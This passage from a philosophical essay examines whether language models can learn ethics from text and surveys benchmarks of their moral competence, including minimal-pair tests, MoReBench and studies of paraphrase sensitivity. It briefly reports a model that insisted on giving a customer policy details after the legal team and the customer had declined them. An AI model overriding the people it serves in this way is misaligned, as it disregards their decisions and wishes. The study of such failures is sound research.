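A further experiment could test the internalist's claim in a model. Researchers could start with a model that says Ana should stop and also calls the ambulance, then find the states that make it act and suppress them. If the model stopped calling but still gave the verdict, and still distinguished the injured man from the one who wants to know the time, it would be very like Brink's amoralist. If the verdict disappeared along with the action, judging and being moved would be connected in that model much as internalists say they are in us. Someone who thinks of caring as Gibbard thinks of planning should want to know the result. An emotivist who insists that disapproval must be felt could dismiss the result either way, and an externalist would already count the verdict as a moral judgement.

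## Whether ethics is easier to learn from text

If moral judgement requires felt experience or caring, ethics is harder for a language model than arithmetic. But ethics is arguably easier than most subjects to learn from text, because people make promises, rules and apologies largely by speaking and writing. A record of what people said therefore contains some of these things themselves, much as a law library contains laws as well as books about them. Descriptions of a mango, by contrast, don't contain its taste. Discourse-constituted morality is the family of views on which actual or idealised discussion creates moral norms in general or makes them valid. If some such view is true, premise 2 of the parrot objection could be false for ethics even if it is true for colour and taste.

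### What people do to norms by talking

The psychologists Li and Tomasello (2021) argue in *On the moral functions of language* that language and morality both evolved because early humans had to cooperate to survive. Some parts of morality need no language. Sympathy and a basic sense of fairness probably came early, and two people can agree to do something together with a look or a gesture.

Li and Tomasello think that people need language for much of the rest. People use it to create norms, for example by committing themselves publicly or declaring that certain slips of paper count as money. They also use it to preserve norms by writing them down and justifying them, to revise norms that seem unfair, and to act on norms when they gossip or give reasons. Small children already do some of this. In one experiment, groups of five-year-olds who had to share out resources with a wheel of fortune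 accepted a fair wheel but often tried to change the rules when the wheel was unfair.

People also need language to settle whom a norm protects. Li and Tomasello suggest that everyone may accept a norm against harming protected people for no reason but disagree about who is protected and which reasons are good enough.

This gives a text-only system plenty to learn from. In the promise case, though, only the promise clearly belongs to the part of morality that people build with words, while the pull to help the injured man belongs mostly to the older part. Li and Tomasello also deny that moral norms are equivalent to conventions, so their account doesn't imply that whatever people have agreed on is right.

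Talk also leaves out much of what people agree on. In another experiment they describe, pairs of young children justified punishing someone. The children tended to cite the rule when the offender had broken a social rule, but when he had done something immoral they tended just to say what he had done, apparently because they assumed their partner shared the value. If adults write in the same way, text will state disputed norms much more often than norms nobody questions. Liu and colleagues have a similar worry. But a network could learn an unstated norm from how people treat "he hit her" as a complete explanation for punishing him.

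Li's (2022) dissertation, *The Development of Language and Morality as Forms of Social Action*, reprints the article and adds an experiment in which children aged four to five and a half discussed with a puppet how to divide things between recipients. Both disagreement from the puppet and requests for a justification encouraged them to decide fairly. Pretraining exposes a model to other people's arguments, but nobody disagrees with the model or asks it to justify a decision.

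### Values as social objects

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, make the bolder claim that models grasp morality before any post-training. In their theory, one experience can pick out another, as a name picks out a person, and a concept is a set of such links. The concept of fairness consists partly of its links with impartiality and with standards for judging behaviour. A child who shouts "That's unfair!" invokes these links as well as complaining, and her use of the word slightly changes what it means for others.

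A value is therefore what they call a social object, the sum of such links over all the members of a society. They call society as a whole, considered as one system of meaning, the social totality. It is full of contradictions, since its members and their ancestors have disagreed about everything. They think that all text taken together is at least a very good model of this totality, and that a language model is a good model of the text. On their view, a language model doesn't need a physical body, and having one might even get in the way. A body would give the model one particular point of view, whereas social objects are what many points of view have in common.

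Pock and colleagues therefore argue that post-training "chisels away" moral systems the model already has and leaves the values of whoever trained it, rather than giving values to an amoral machine. They accept that some alignment is necessary, and prefer methods that give the model a written list of principles because it already has the concepts those principles use.

The argument depends on a fairly thin notion of grasping. A historian might know what a dozen honour codes required and how each arose from the others, without learning from this what she ought to do. A model that contained every conception of fairness would be in a similar position. Pock and colleagues give the example of a model that treats helping a friend spread fake news as acceptable, and suggest that we might read this as evidence of a real system of moral meaning instead of correcting it. Perhaps the model does reflect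 such a system, since plenty of people put loyalty to friends first. But if we can read any verdict this way, we can't use the theory to tell when a model has made a moral mistake. Pock and colleagues admit that choosing which values a model should have takes further moral argument.

### Moral words as places in a network

Moral functionalism is more specific about what the links are. Despite its name, it is a theory of what moral words mean, and one can hold it without being a functionalist about minds. Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, argue that moral words get their meanings from their places in folk morality, a network of beliefs about right and wrong that people mostly share. The network has three kinds of clause:

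- *Input clauses* lead from ordinary facts to moral verdicts. Inflicting suffering is bad, and telling the truth is very often what one ought to do.
- *Internal role clauses* connect moral words with each other. For example, most people would accept that doing what is best is always permissible.
- *Output clauses* connect moral beliefs with behaviour. People who believe that they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

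To define "right", write the whole network as one long sentence *T* and replace each of its *n* moral words with a variable. If *xᵢ* is the variable that replaces "right", then

$$y \text{ is right} \iff \exists x_1 \dots \exists x_n\,[\,y \text{ has } x_i \;\&\; T(x_1,\dots,x_n)\,]$$

In words, an act is right if it has whatever property fills the place of "right" in the network.

The definition contains no moral words, which helps with Harnad's problem of the Chinese dictionary. The input and output clauses connect the moral words with people getting hurt and other people stopping to help them. A model that understood the ordinary words could therefore learn the moral ones from the network, without any special sense for rightness. But "suffering" is one of the ordinary words, and anyone who doubts that a model can have the concept of pain will also doubt that it can understand "suffering".

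Jackson and Pettit's account of how children learn moral words also gives some reason to think a text-only system could learn them. Parents point to examples of wrong acts and the features that make them wrong, show how to reason about them, and explain what behaviour a moral judgement calls for. Advice columns do much the same. A model could learn the output clauses, which link moral judgements to behaviour, as facts about people without tending to act on them itself. Whether that would be enough depends on whether internalists or externalists are right, and Jackson and Pettit don't take sides here.

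They also think that current folk morality contains inconsistencies and some attitudes that people ought to drop, so they prefer to define moral words by *mature* folk morality, the theory people would converge on after correcting these faults. They concede that people might never converge, and might instead end up with several consistent moralities that share a lot but give "right" slightly different meanings. A model trained on everybody's text would then have learned several overlapping meanings, and some moral questions would have no single answer.

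### Asking about slavery

How much of ethics a text can contain depends on what makes a moral norm correct. There are at least three accounts:

- *Actual convention.* A norm is correct in a society if people there accept it.
- *Idealised discussion.* A norm is correct if everyone it affects could accept it in a fair discussion, whether or not they ever have one.
- *Independent fact.* Some things are wrong whatever anyone accepts or would accept.

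Suppose developers train a model only on texts from a slaveholding society. Most are sermons, laws, newspapers and bills of sale that defend slavery or take it for granted. A few are by dissenters, including people who escaped. Someone then asks the model whether slavery is wrong.

If convention makes norms correct, a model trained on a slaveholding society's texts can learn the correct answer very well, which is that slavery is permissible there. On this account, dissenters are evidence that acceptance was incomplete, but they were mistaken about what morality required of their neighbours until enough people agreed with them. Most of us will take this as a reason to reject the account. It is also unclear whether the model would have learned the society's conventions, because enslaved people belonged to the society too and wrote very few of the texts.

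The best-known version of the idealised account is the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's. His discourse principle, stated in *Communicative Ethics* (1998), is that a norm can claim validity only if everyone concerned could accept it in a practical discourse, a discussion in which people justify norms to each other. For moral norms, everyone must also be able to accept, without coercion, the foreseeable consequences for each person if people generally followed the norm. A proper discussion excludes nobody who could make a relevant contribution and gives all participants an equal chance to speak. Participants must mean what they say and be swayed only by the better reasons.

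Slavery fails this test immediately, since it depends on coercing some of the people concerned. The model could learn this too, though less directly. The dissenters supply the arguments, and some of them report what slavery was like. Even the slaveholders' own texts contain evidence, since an advertisement for a runaway shows that at least one person did not accept the arrangement. A model that had learned from the sermons that one should treat others as one would wish to be treated could apply that rule to the runaway and conclude that slavery was wrong.

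If nine in ten of its training texts defend slavery, a base model asked for an opinion will usually defend it too. But the model will also have learned the case against slavery, and might give it if asked what an enslaved person would say.

If slavery is wrong independently of what anyone would agree to, texts are only evidence about its morality, just as geology texts are only evidence about rocks. Nothing in the texts marks slavery's opponents as reliable. People in slaveholding societies faced the same difficulty, but some still recognized that slavery was wrong, partly through argument and partly by seeing what it did to people. A text-only model has the arguments, but only descriptions of what those people saw. Some philosophers hold that moral facts involve special properties that only moral words can pick out. Jackson and Pettit object that it is hard to see how anyone could have justified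 beliefs about which things have these properties, which is as much a problem for people as for models.

The claim that ethics is easy to learn from text is strongest on the convention account, but that account also gives the worst answer about slavery. On the idealised account, the record contains much of the material for a correct answer but not the answer itself. If moral facts are independent, ethics is no easier to learn from text than other subjects.

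Models similar to the one in the example now exist. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several whose training texts end at dates from 1875 to 1930. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller of two models produced a stock antisemitic figure of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one produced text in the style of a population study, with made-up numbers. The text put 700,000 foreign Jews in a province and, three lines away, gave the province's total Jewish population as only 82,000. Given a neutral opening, the larger model produced a birth notice. These results come from one prompt of each kind, but they fit the expectation that such a model will repeat whatever its sources usually said about a topic.

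In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used Talkie, a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1930. They had 240 people guess how either Talkie or a current OpenAI model would judge various situations, such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support her. Those who guessed Talkie's judgments then lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7, while the other group's rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. The researchers warn, however, that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people of the time believed. They also sampled the models repeatedly and favoured each model's most frequent position, so that each situation had one answer. This is sensible for a guessing game, but it removes the dissent that Talkie may also have learned. For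 the slavery question, it would be more informative to ask such a model whether the people affected by a practice could freely accept it, and then see whether its verdict changes.

Text written over a long period also shows norms changing. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, built 18 models from nine centuries of text to help researchers develop methods for tracking and predicting moral change. A model that had learned how people came to reject slavery might apply the same arguments to something its own society still accepts. It would have to tell moral improvements from mere trends, though, because texts also record societies becoming crueller.

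### Habermas's validity claims and Monti's objection

Habermas's theory looks favourable to language models because he holds that when everyone agrees on a norm after a thorough discussion, their agreement helps to make the norm valid. The same kind of agreement that the cyclist's leg is broken would be a good sign that it is, but wouldn't help to make it true.

But Habermas also holds that the discussion has to take place. Nobody can validate a norm alone by imagining what others would say, and a model that writes every participant's part can likewise at most predict how the discussion would go.

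Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, argues that a chatbot can't be a full participant either. He starts from Habermas's view that anyone who speaks to reach an understanding makes three validity claims, which listeners may challenge. Suppose Ana's passenger says, "You ought to stop. He's hurt, and I'm worried about him." She claims that the man is hurt (truth), that the norm she appeals to is a good one and she is in a position to urge it on Ana (rightness), and that she really is worried (sincerity). Ana could challenge these claims by answering that he's only resting, that it's none of the passenger's business, or that the passenger doesn't sound very worried.

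For Habermas, each claim depends on a different relation to the lifeworld, the background of experience and practice that speakers share. Truth concerns the objective world, rightness concerns the social world of relationships between people, and sincerity concerns the speaker's own inner world. Monti argues that a chatbot has none of these relations. It doesn't live in an environment where it could check its statements, it has no social relationships as anyone's peer, and it has no inner states to be sincere about. He concludes that it displays communicative performance without full communicative competence, the know-how to seek mutual understanding with others who share one's world. He calls whatever competence it has "structurally derivative" of claims that people made in the training text.

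Monti adds that participants must be able to question the norms they follow. If developers ban a word, he writes, the chatbot can't use it and can't contest or revise the ban. He thinks better explanations from chatbots would bring them closer to a real dialogue but would not be enough.

His point about truth is the easiest to answer. A current model can search for news, run code or look at a photograph of the road, so it can check some of its statements without living anywhere. The example of the banned word isn't very convincing either. A chatbot can argue against a rule its developer imposed but can't repeal it, and many employees are in the same position.

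Rightness is a harder case. Habermas's conditions forbid excluding anyone who could make a relevant contribution, and a chatbot makes one if it points out that nobody has consulted the tenants about a new housing rule. But Habermas speaks of *subjects* capable of speech and action, so Monti could reply that people may use the point without counting the chatbot as a participant. That reply seems right for the housing rule, since the chatbot won't have to live under it.

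On sincerity, Monti is probably too quick to say that a model has nothing that could correspond to its words. Sofroniew and colleagues found states in Claude that influence its behavior, so researchers could partly check whether a concern Claude expresses matches those states. They couldn't check in this way whether Claude feels anything, and Monti thinks sincerity requires feeling.

Monti's own work supplies a reply to the objection that a model's moral competence is derivative. *AI Enters Public Discourse* (Monti, 2024) notes that, for Habermas, a person's mind develops by taking in an "objective mind", the stock of shared meanings that a culture keeps in its language and symbols, and that language models learn from the same stock. Everyone's moral competence is therefore derivative at first. Monti answers that a child who takes in these meanings becomes someone with a life of her own to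 plan and account for, while a model remains unattached to any particular life. This difference matters a great deal for whether a model can help to make a norm valid, but less for whether it can follow one. A court reporter who has sat through thousands of trials may know very well what counts as a good excuse, though she has no right to speak in any of them. Similarly, a model might keep score of an argument in Brandom's sense without being a party to it.

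Even a valid set of norms wouldn't settle Ana's case. Habermas treats applying norms as a further problem. Everyone could accept that people should keep promises and that they should help the injured, but a model that had learned both norms from text would still have to work out which one fits the situation on the road.

### Whose talk the record contains

All these arguments assume that the text represents the discussion, but it does so unevenly. *Chronologic* (2026), a study of how well models can represent the past, points out that written records are a biased sample of what people did, and that compressing them into a model may smooth out the remaining differences. Pock and colleagues make a similar argument about the present. They say that cultures that pass on their morality mainly by speech are barely represented compared with others, and that models' errors about minorities worsen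 existing inequalities.

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, tested six open models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. He told each model which of 19 countries or cultures to answer for, gave it a 36-item questionnaire about moral values 50 times, and compared the answers with those of people from the same places. He concludes that models make the moral views of different cultures look more alike than they are. One of the Mistral models gave answers that didn't differ reliably between cultures on 34 of the 36 items. All the models matched people's answers poorly for Japan, while several matched them well for Belgium.

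The results were very uneven, however. The smaller Qwen model, from Alibaba, distinguished between cultures on all but two items and came closer to people's answers overall than one ten times its size. Some models also represented South Africa and Nigeria well. And because the prompt did little more than name a place, a poor answer might mean that the model had learned about the culture's values but didn't use that knowledge. Münker tested no models with more than 123 billion parameters, and none from OpenAI or Anthropic. His study is good evidence that one can't assume a model represents everyone, but weaker evidence about what models can learn from text.

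The language of the question also matters. Monti cites studies in which a model's expressed values varied erratically between languages. If a chatbot told Ana in English to stop and in Polish to drive on, the difference might reflect what English and Polish speakers have written, but it could also be an accident of training.

Gaps in the written record are most serious on the idealised account, because the people missing from the record are often those whose acceptance a norm needs. Several American slave states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. A model trained on what their owners wrote might infer from runaway notices that people refused to be slaves, but it would learn very little about what those people thought they were owed.

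## Whether models' answers follow moral reasons

Even if text contains enough about promises and injuries to teach a model what matters morally, the model might learn only what good answers look like. Nobody can tell from one answer which of these it has learned, and Haas and co-authors describe this as the facsimile problem. The problem is worst for famous dilemmas, because a model's training text will include the dilemma, the usual verdicts and decades of commentary on both.

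Asking people to rate a model's answers doesn't help much in determining whether they follow moral reasons. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, an experiment from 2024, people rated a language model's moral evaluations above other people's, especially when the act directly harmed someone. One explanation the researchers consider is that the model's justifications were more impartial and nuanced. Those are good qualities in an adviser, but they are easy to copy.

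### Adversarial and confirmatory tests

Haas and co-authors propose adversarial tests that an imitator should fail. According to UAB Reporter, the questions must be new to the models and written so that a model can't succeed by guessing what people want to hear. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Presumably it works because the story resembles incest, which almost every text condemns, but nobody in it has done what makes incest wrong. Testers should also repeat each question in different words and formats. Haas and co-authors cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to pick from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

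Confirmatory tests check whether a model's answers follow the pattern that competence would produce. The tester writes a scenario and varies its details, some morally relevant and some not. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it usually isn't if the lie keeps a surprise party secret. So a competent model should change its verdict when the tester adds the party, but not when she changes the day of the week.

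These tests don't settle which verdicts are right when cultures disagree. Haas and co-authors think settling that may eventually take a global effort to write evaluations for particular cultures. The promise case avoids this difficulty because hardly anyone thinks Ana should leave an injured man on an empty road.

### A minimal pair for Ana

A minimal pair is two cases that differ in one respect. Here the first two versions of Ana's case differ by a single word, and the third keeps the facts of the first but changes the wording:

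- *Leg.* Ana has promised to drive a friend to the airport. On an empty road she comes across a cyclist with a deep cut in his leg.
- *Tyre.* Ana has promised to drive a friend to the airport. On an empty road she comes across a cyclist with a deep cut in his tyre.
- *Reworded.* Ana's mate is counting on her for a lift to his flight, because she said she'd take him. There's nobody about except a bloke with a bike, and his leg is gashed open.

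Ana should stop if the man's problem is his leg, however the story is worded. If it is his tyre, she should probably drive on and perhaps phone someone for him.

A model's answer can vary from one attempt to the next, so a tester might put each version to it a hundred times. Let *p* be the share of replies that tell Ana to stop. Then

$$R=|p_{\text{leg}}-p_{\text{tyre}}|\qquad\text{and}\qquad W=|p_{\text{leg}}-p_{\text{reworded}}|$$

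measure how much the injury affects the advice (*R*) and how much the wording does (*W*).

| | *W* is small | *W* is large |
|---|---|---|
| *R* is large | The advice follows the injury, as competence requires. | The injury affects the advice, but so does something irrelevant. |
| *R* is small | The model has a fixed habit, such as always stopping for strangers. | The wording matters more than the injury, as the parrot objection predicts. |

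One pair of cases proves little, since a defender of the objection could point out that "cut" and "leg" occur together in many texts about getting help. A good set of cases should therefore include some in which the words suggest one verdict and the reasons support another. For example, a man covered in blood may be an actor between takes, and a man who says he's fine may show signs of concussion, such as asking Ana her name for the third time. A system that only matched words would stop for the actor and drive past the man with concussion. If a model got both cases right, along with hundreds of new ones like them, it would be hard to argue that it relied on surface cues in emergencies.

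### What most studies have tested

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluated models' ethical competence. Sixty-six used a fixed set of cases, which later models may have been trained on. Fifty-two compared the model's verdicts with a reference answer, such as a majority of crowdworkers, and 33 asked the model to justify its verdict. Only 28 checked whether verdicts stayed consistent across similar cases or repeated questions, and three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

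Snoswell and colleagues mainly object that nearly all the papers gave the model a tidy story with most of the irrelevant details already removed. If a story mentions only a promise, a cut leg and an empty road, a model needs no skill to find the details that matter. By their count, only one paper required a model to find the relevant details in a raw stream of information.

They also object to comparing verdicts with a "ground truth", because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. This is a good reason not to mark a model wrong on abortion, but a weaker reason to avoid reference answers altogether, since a test is of little use if a model can abandon the cyclist without being marked wrong.

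### When nobody points out what matters

In a 2025 study, Kilov and colleagues tried to measure directly whether models notice what matters morally in a case. They divided moral competence into five skills: identifying the morally relevant features, weighing them, saying why they matter, combining them into a conclusion, and recognising what further information would help. Six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3) and a group of ordinary people analysed 12 published cases. Then 590 other people read pairs of answers and chose the better one on each skill.

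The researchers turned these choices into a score β for each model, with the human answers at zero. The chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}}$$

GPT-4o scored 0.33 on identifying relevant features, so judges would prefer its answer to a human's about 58% of the time. Three other models also beat the human answers on this skill, and no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five skills.

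For a second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases, removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. This time, three of the six models did worse than people at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.14 to −0.35, or from winning about 53% of comparisons to about 41%. The other three models did about as well as people. There were no significant differences in giving reasons or reaching conclusions. Professional philosophers also took part in this experiment and did no better than anyone else.

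The paper calls this a striking reversal. The drop is real, but the comparison favored the humans because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case and used each model's first answer. The cases also changed in several ways at once, so the models may have struggled with the irrelevant details, the neutral wording, or cases they hadn't read before. All six models are now well out of date.

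A year later, much of the same team reached a more favorable conclusion in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026). They had GPT-5.4 write thousands of cases, kept 1,000, and asked eight newer models to list the morally relevant features of each. They then added distractions: irrelevant details, an unrelated chat history, or a short emotional story placed before the case. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but a comparison using text vectors found that the lists' content remained similar for all eight models.

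This tests only half of what a minimal pair tests. A model that answered "harm, honesty and fairness" to every case would be perfectly stable. The researchers rely on earlier studies to show that models do well on cases without distractions, which makes such uniform answers unlikely, but those studies used different cases.

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), the source of the emotional stories, found that they could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30% even in fairly clear-cut cases. Both results may be right. After reading a sad story, a model could still list the cyclist's injury but give different advice about it. The second result matters more here because competence in the strict sense depends on what the advice responds to. However, its researchers warn that what counts as morally irrelevant is open to dispute.

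### MoReBench and the argument over its scores

The most ambitious of these projects is *MOREBENCH* (2025). Fifty-three experts, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for judging answers to 1,000 moral dilemmas. Some dilemmas concern advice to a person, and others concern what an AI agent should do itself. Each criterion has a weight from +3, for a point that a good answer must make, down to −3, for something it must avoid. Another language model checks which criteria an answer meets. In simplified form, the score is

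$$100\times\frac{\text{weight of good points made}+\text{weight of bad points avoided}}{\text{total weight}}$$

A rubric for Ana's case might give 3 points for noticing that the man is hurt and alone, 2 for discussing what she owes her friend, 1 for suggesting a phone call, and −3 for telling her to drive on. The reply "Stop, he's hurt and there's nobody else. Ring your friend" would get 7 out of 9, or 78%, if avoiding the last item earns 3 points. The advice is excellent, but it loses 2 points because it is too short to discuss what Ana owes her friend.

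The researchers mostly scored the reasoning that models write before they answer. On average, this reasoning met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about integrating and trading off considerations. (The paper's text gives 41.5% for the second figure, but its model-by-model results average 47.9%.) Skill at maths and coding didn't predict a model's score. In several families the smallest model scored higher than the largest, perhaps because small models write out more of their reasoning and so happen to meet more criteria.

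In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar argue that the low scores came from the test. The experts had written rubrics listing everything a good answer might include, while the models had written answers. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics too, those by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of what was in the human rubrics, compared with 68% to 72% for the same models' ordinary answers.

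This comparison is fair, and it shows that the models can identify what is relevant. It doesn't show that they are especially good at it, because Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, covered 81%. Perhaps even tiny models have learned a great deal about ethics. Or perhaps any long list of moral points covers most of another, since so many dilemmas involve honesty, harm and the interests of everyone affected. Researchers could find out by checking how much of a human rubric is covered by a model's rubric for a *different* dilemma.

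Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that appeared only in the models' rubrics or only in those of professional philosophers, in 100 cases chosen to favour the philosophers. Across 11 models, the models' rubrics had 5,748 such points and the philosophers' had 2,542. But nearly half of the models' extra points were about practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way or suggesting concrete steps. For points about consequences, duties, rights and roles, the totals were close, at 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for the philosophers.

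Their last argument is about the human rubrics. Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion shouldn't depend on one particular line of argument, and GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the criteria as breaking this rule. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these and a Google model checked the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original criteria were probably unfair, but more general criteria are also easier to meet. On the new version, Gemma 3 4B, another very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the test barely separates them and can't measure how well the stronger model reasons.

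Lazar adds in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a 2026 essay, that nobody knows what a score of 60% or 70% means without a human score to compare it with. MoReBench contains something close to a human score. To check the rubrics, experts wrote 500-word analyses of 30 cases, and the good ones averaged 0.53 and 0.55 under the same scoring rule. If that is the same scale as the models' scores, the experts did worse than the models. Length may explain part of the gap, since longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion.

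Lazar co-wrote the survey, both of the Kilov studies and the reply to MoReBench. Much of the evidence on each side therefore comes from one group of researchers. He now thinks that moral competence about single cases is "either solved or solvable", at least when the case is a written story. He writes that models are better than people, including philosophers, at identifying what is morally relevant. The 2025 experiments don't show this, because the first included no philosophers and in the second no model did significantly better than ordinary people.

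A model can also list the right considerations without basing its answer on them. It could put the injury at the top of its rubric and still tell Ana to stop because of the question's wording. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their results don't settle whether models judge for the right reasons.

### Mature-sounding reasons everywhere

The best-known recent argument that models only imitate moral reasoning is *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, by Kasat, Singh and colleagues. It uses a scale from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who asked people about moral dilemmas. In one, Heinz's wife is dying, a druggist is charging ten times what her medicine costs to make, and Heinz can't raise the money. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should steal the medicine, and sorted people's reasons into six stages. At stages 1 and 2 people talk about punishment and self-interest, at 3 and 4 about other people's expectations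 and the law, and at 5 and 6 about principles such as a right to life.

Researchers gave thirteen models six classic dilemmas, including Heinz's and one about a broken promise, using three kinds of prompt. Other language models then assigned the more than 600 answers to stages of moral development. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the answers, compared with about 20% for people, who are mostly at stage 4. Even Ministral 8B, a small model, averaged 5.17. Each model also stayed at nearly the same stage across dilemmas. The researchers take this as evidence of moral ventriloquism, meaning mature rhetoric without the development behind it.

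The finding about language is convincing, and it is useful to know. If nearly every model talks about dignity and universal rights, then talking that way is no sign that a model reasons well. The step from there to ventriloquism is much weaker:

- *The comparison with people.* A philosophy professor might also argue from principles in all six dilemmas, and nobody would accuse her of ventriloquism. Children reach principled reasoning late, if at all, but a machine that learned from adults' writing needn't pass through the same stages.
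- *The consistency.* The paper treats a constant stage as a sign that models ignore the problem in front of them. But an answer about Heinz that appeals to the value of life and an answer about a doctor that appeals to honesty can both be at stage 5. The stage is the same while the reasons are different.
- *The scale.* Developers reward models for talking about rights and avoiding harm, and Kohlberg's top stages consist largely of such talk. The researchers admit that this may make their argument circular. They point to a coding model with less training of this kind, which used a sparser moral vocabulary. But its average stage was 5.33, higher than GPT-4o's 5.22.
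- *The judges.* GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and a Llama model gave similar average scores. Since all three had similar training, they could easily share a weakness for grand moral language. No human raters checked them.

The paper also reports a more worrying result, which it calls moral decoupling. Some models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave principled justifications for choices that the researchers associate with lower stages. If a model's reasons have nothing to do with its choices, that is strong evidence against moral competence. However, Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, not choices. One person might refuse to steal the drug because he fears prison, and another because she thinks everyone's property deserves respect. So a principled argument for a law-abiding choice needn't be incoherent. Across all the models, reasons and choices were fairly closely associated.

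The researchers suggest a better test, which would use dilemmas in which the wrong action sounds nobler. For example, someone could tell a model that Ana is torn between "honouring the sacred trust of a lifelong friendship" and "dealing with some bloke's leg". A model that only imitates moral language should tend to favour the friendship.

### Ninety-nine points from a paraphrase

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* comes closest to a large-scale minimal-pair study. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model provides technical support and must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned it down because of the cost. The researchers wrote five versions of each situation that differed only in wording. They also raised the stakes in five steps, which in the support job went from a trivial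 fee to half the customer's monthly pension, and ran every combination 100 times.

The models clearly responded to some of the factors that mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and job, raising the stakes either moved the decisions fairly steadily in one direction or left them roughly unchanged.

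But the models' answers also depended heavily on wording. Rewording a situation changed how often a model took an action by as much as 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one situation. In the terms of Ana's case, *R* and *W* were both often large.

The researchers chose situations in which either decision was defensible, so a small nudge might tip the balance. This only partly explains the result, because a model that found the choice evenly balanced should pick each option about half the time, however the situation was worded. If it almost never acts under one wording and almost always acts under another, the wording is determining its choice. However, the 99-point difference is the most extreme result from many comparisons, and there were only three jobs. The paper gives no reason to think that rewording would make these models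 leave a bleeding cyclist, and I doubt it would.

 The paper's conclusion that such agents aren't yet the kind of thing that alignment can apply to is therefore too strong.

Its scoring also rewards steadiness, which isn't always a virtue. In a job involving a chemical leak, several models scored close to the maximum by deferring to the engineer however bad the leak was. But they did adapt when the researchers changed the situation so that one option was plainly best. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes failed to adapt in a job at a financial company. It prioritized openness so strongly that it insisted on giving a customer details of a data policy, even after the legal team said the internal documents contained errors and the customer said he would rather read the policy online.

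Lazar describes another test for this kind of incoherence. His group took descriptions of outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, with increasing amounts of whatever made the outcome worth choosing. They then had models choose between these and other outcomes. A model with coherent preferences should choose an outcome more often as it gets better. The best models scored between 70% and 80% on this measure, and a base model scored 10%. Post-training evidently makes a model's preferences much more coherent, but Lazar regards coherence across cases as the main thing that models still lack.

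Developers have since released stronger models than any in these studies. Oh and Demberg's experiments included models from the Llama 2 generation, and the models that did worse than people at noticing what mattered date from early 2025 or before, so we can't infer much about current systems from either result. The results on paraphrases are harder to dismiss as out of date, because the two models with the largest swings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were among the newest tested.

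### Would people pass?

People might not do very well on these tests either. As Brophy noted, people often find their reasons after reaching a moral verdict, and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that this is the usual order. In a 2012 Swedish experiment, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked people to mark their views on moral questions, then used a trick clipboard to reverse some of the statements. Most participants accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for the opposite of what they had marked. Simmons's models did something similar when they justified whatever verdict the prompt gave them.

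Wording affects people too. In a 1981 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, 72% of one group preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 people from a disease. Only 22% of another group chose the same programme when the description said that 400 people would die. That 50-point swing is about the size that eight of the nine models exceeded. Nobody gave people the five paraphrases about the elderly customer, so it isn't known whether their answers would have varied less than the models' answers.

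Where people and older models have been compared directly, people look more coherent, but not very coherent. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues that compared the abstract values people and models endorsed with their judgements about concrete cases. People's values explained between 17% and 38% of the variation in their judgements, compared with between 1% and 10% for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1.

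Someone who identifies their reasons only after acting can still be morally competent. A driver might slam on the brakes when she sees a man bleeding and only later work out why she had to stop. Her decision still depended on his injury, since she would have driven past a man with a flat tyre. Even if her explanation is a guess about herself, it may be correct. The same could be true of a model, so it is better to change the facts of a case and see how the model's verdict changes than to grade its explanation.

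It would be unfair to say that models lack moral competence because they fail a test most people would also fail, but their failures can still do harm. Lazar points out that courts, other people's reactions and a reasonable moral psychology help limit human inconsistency, and models have few equivalents so far. Models' failures can also affect more people. If a friend gives Ana bad advice because of how she phrased her question, that affects Ana and the cyclist. A popular model with the same weakness could give the same bad advice to everyone who phrases the question that way.

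## What is found inside the models

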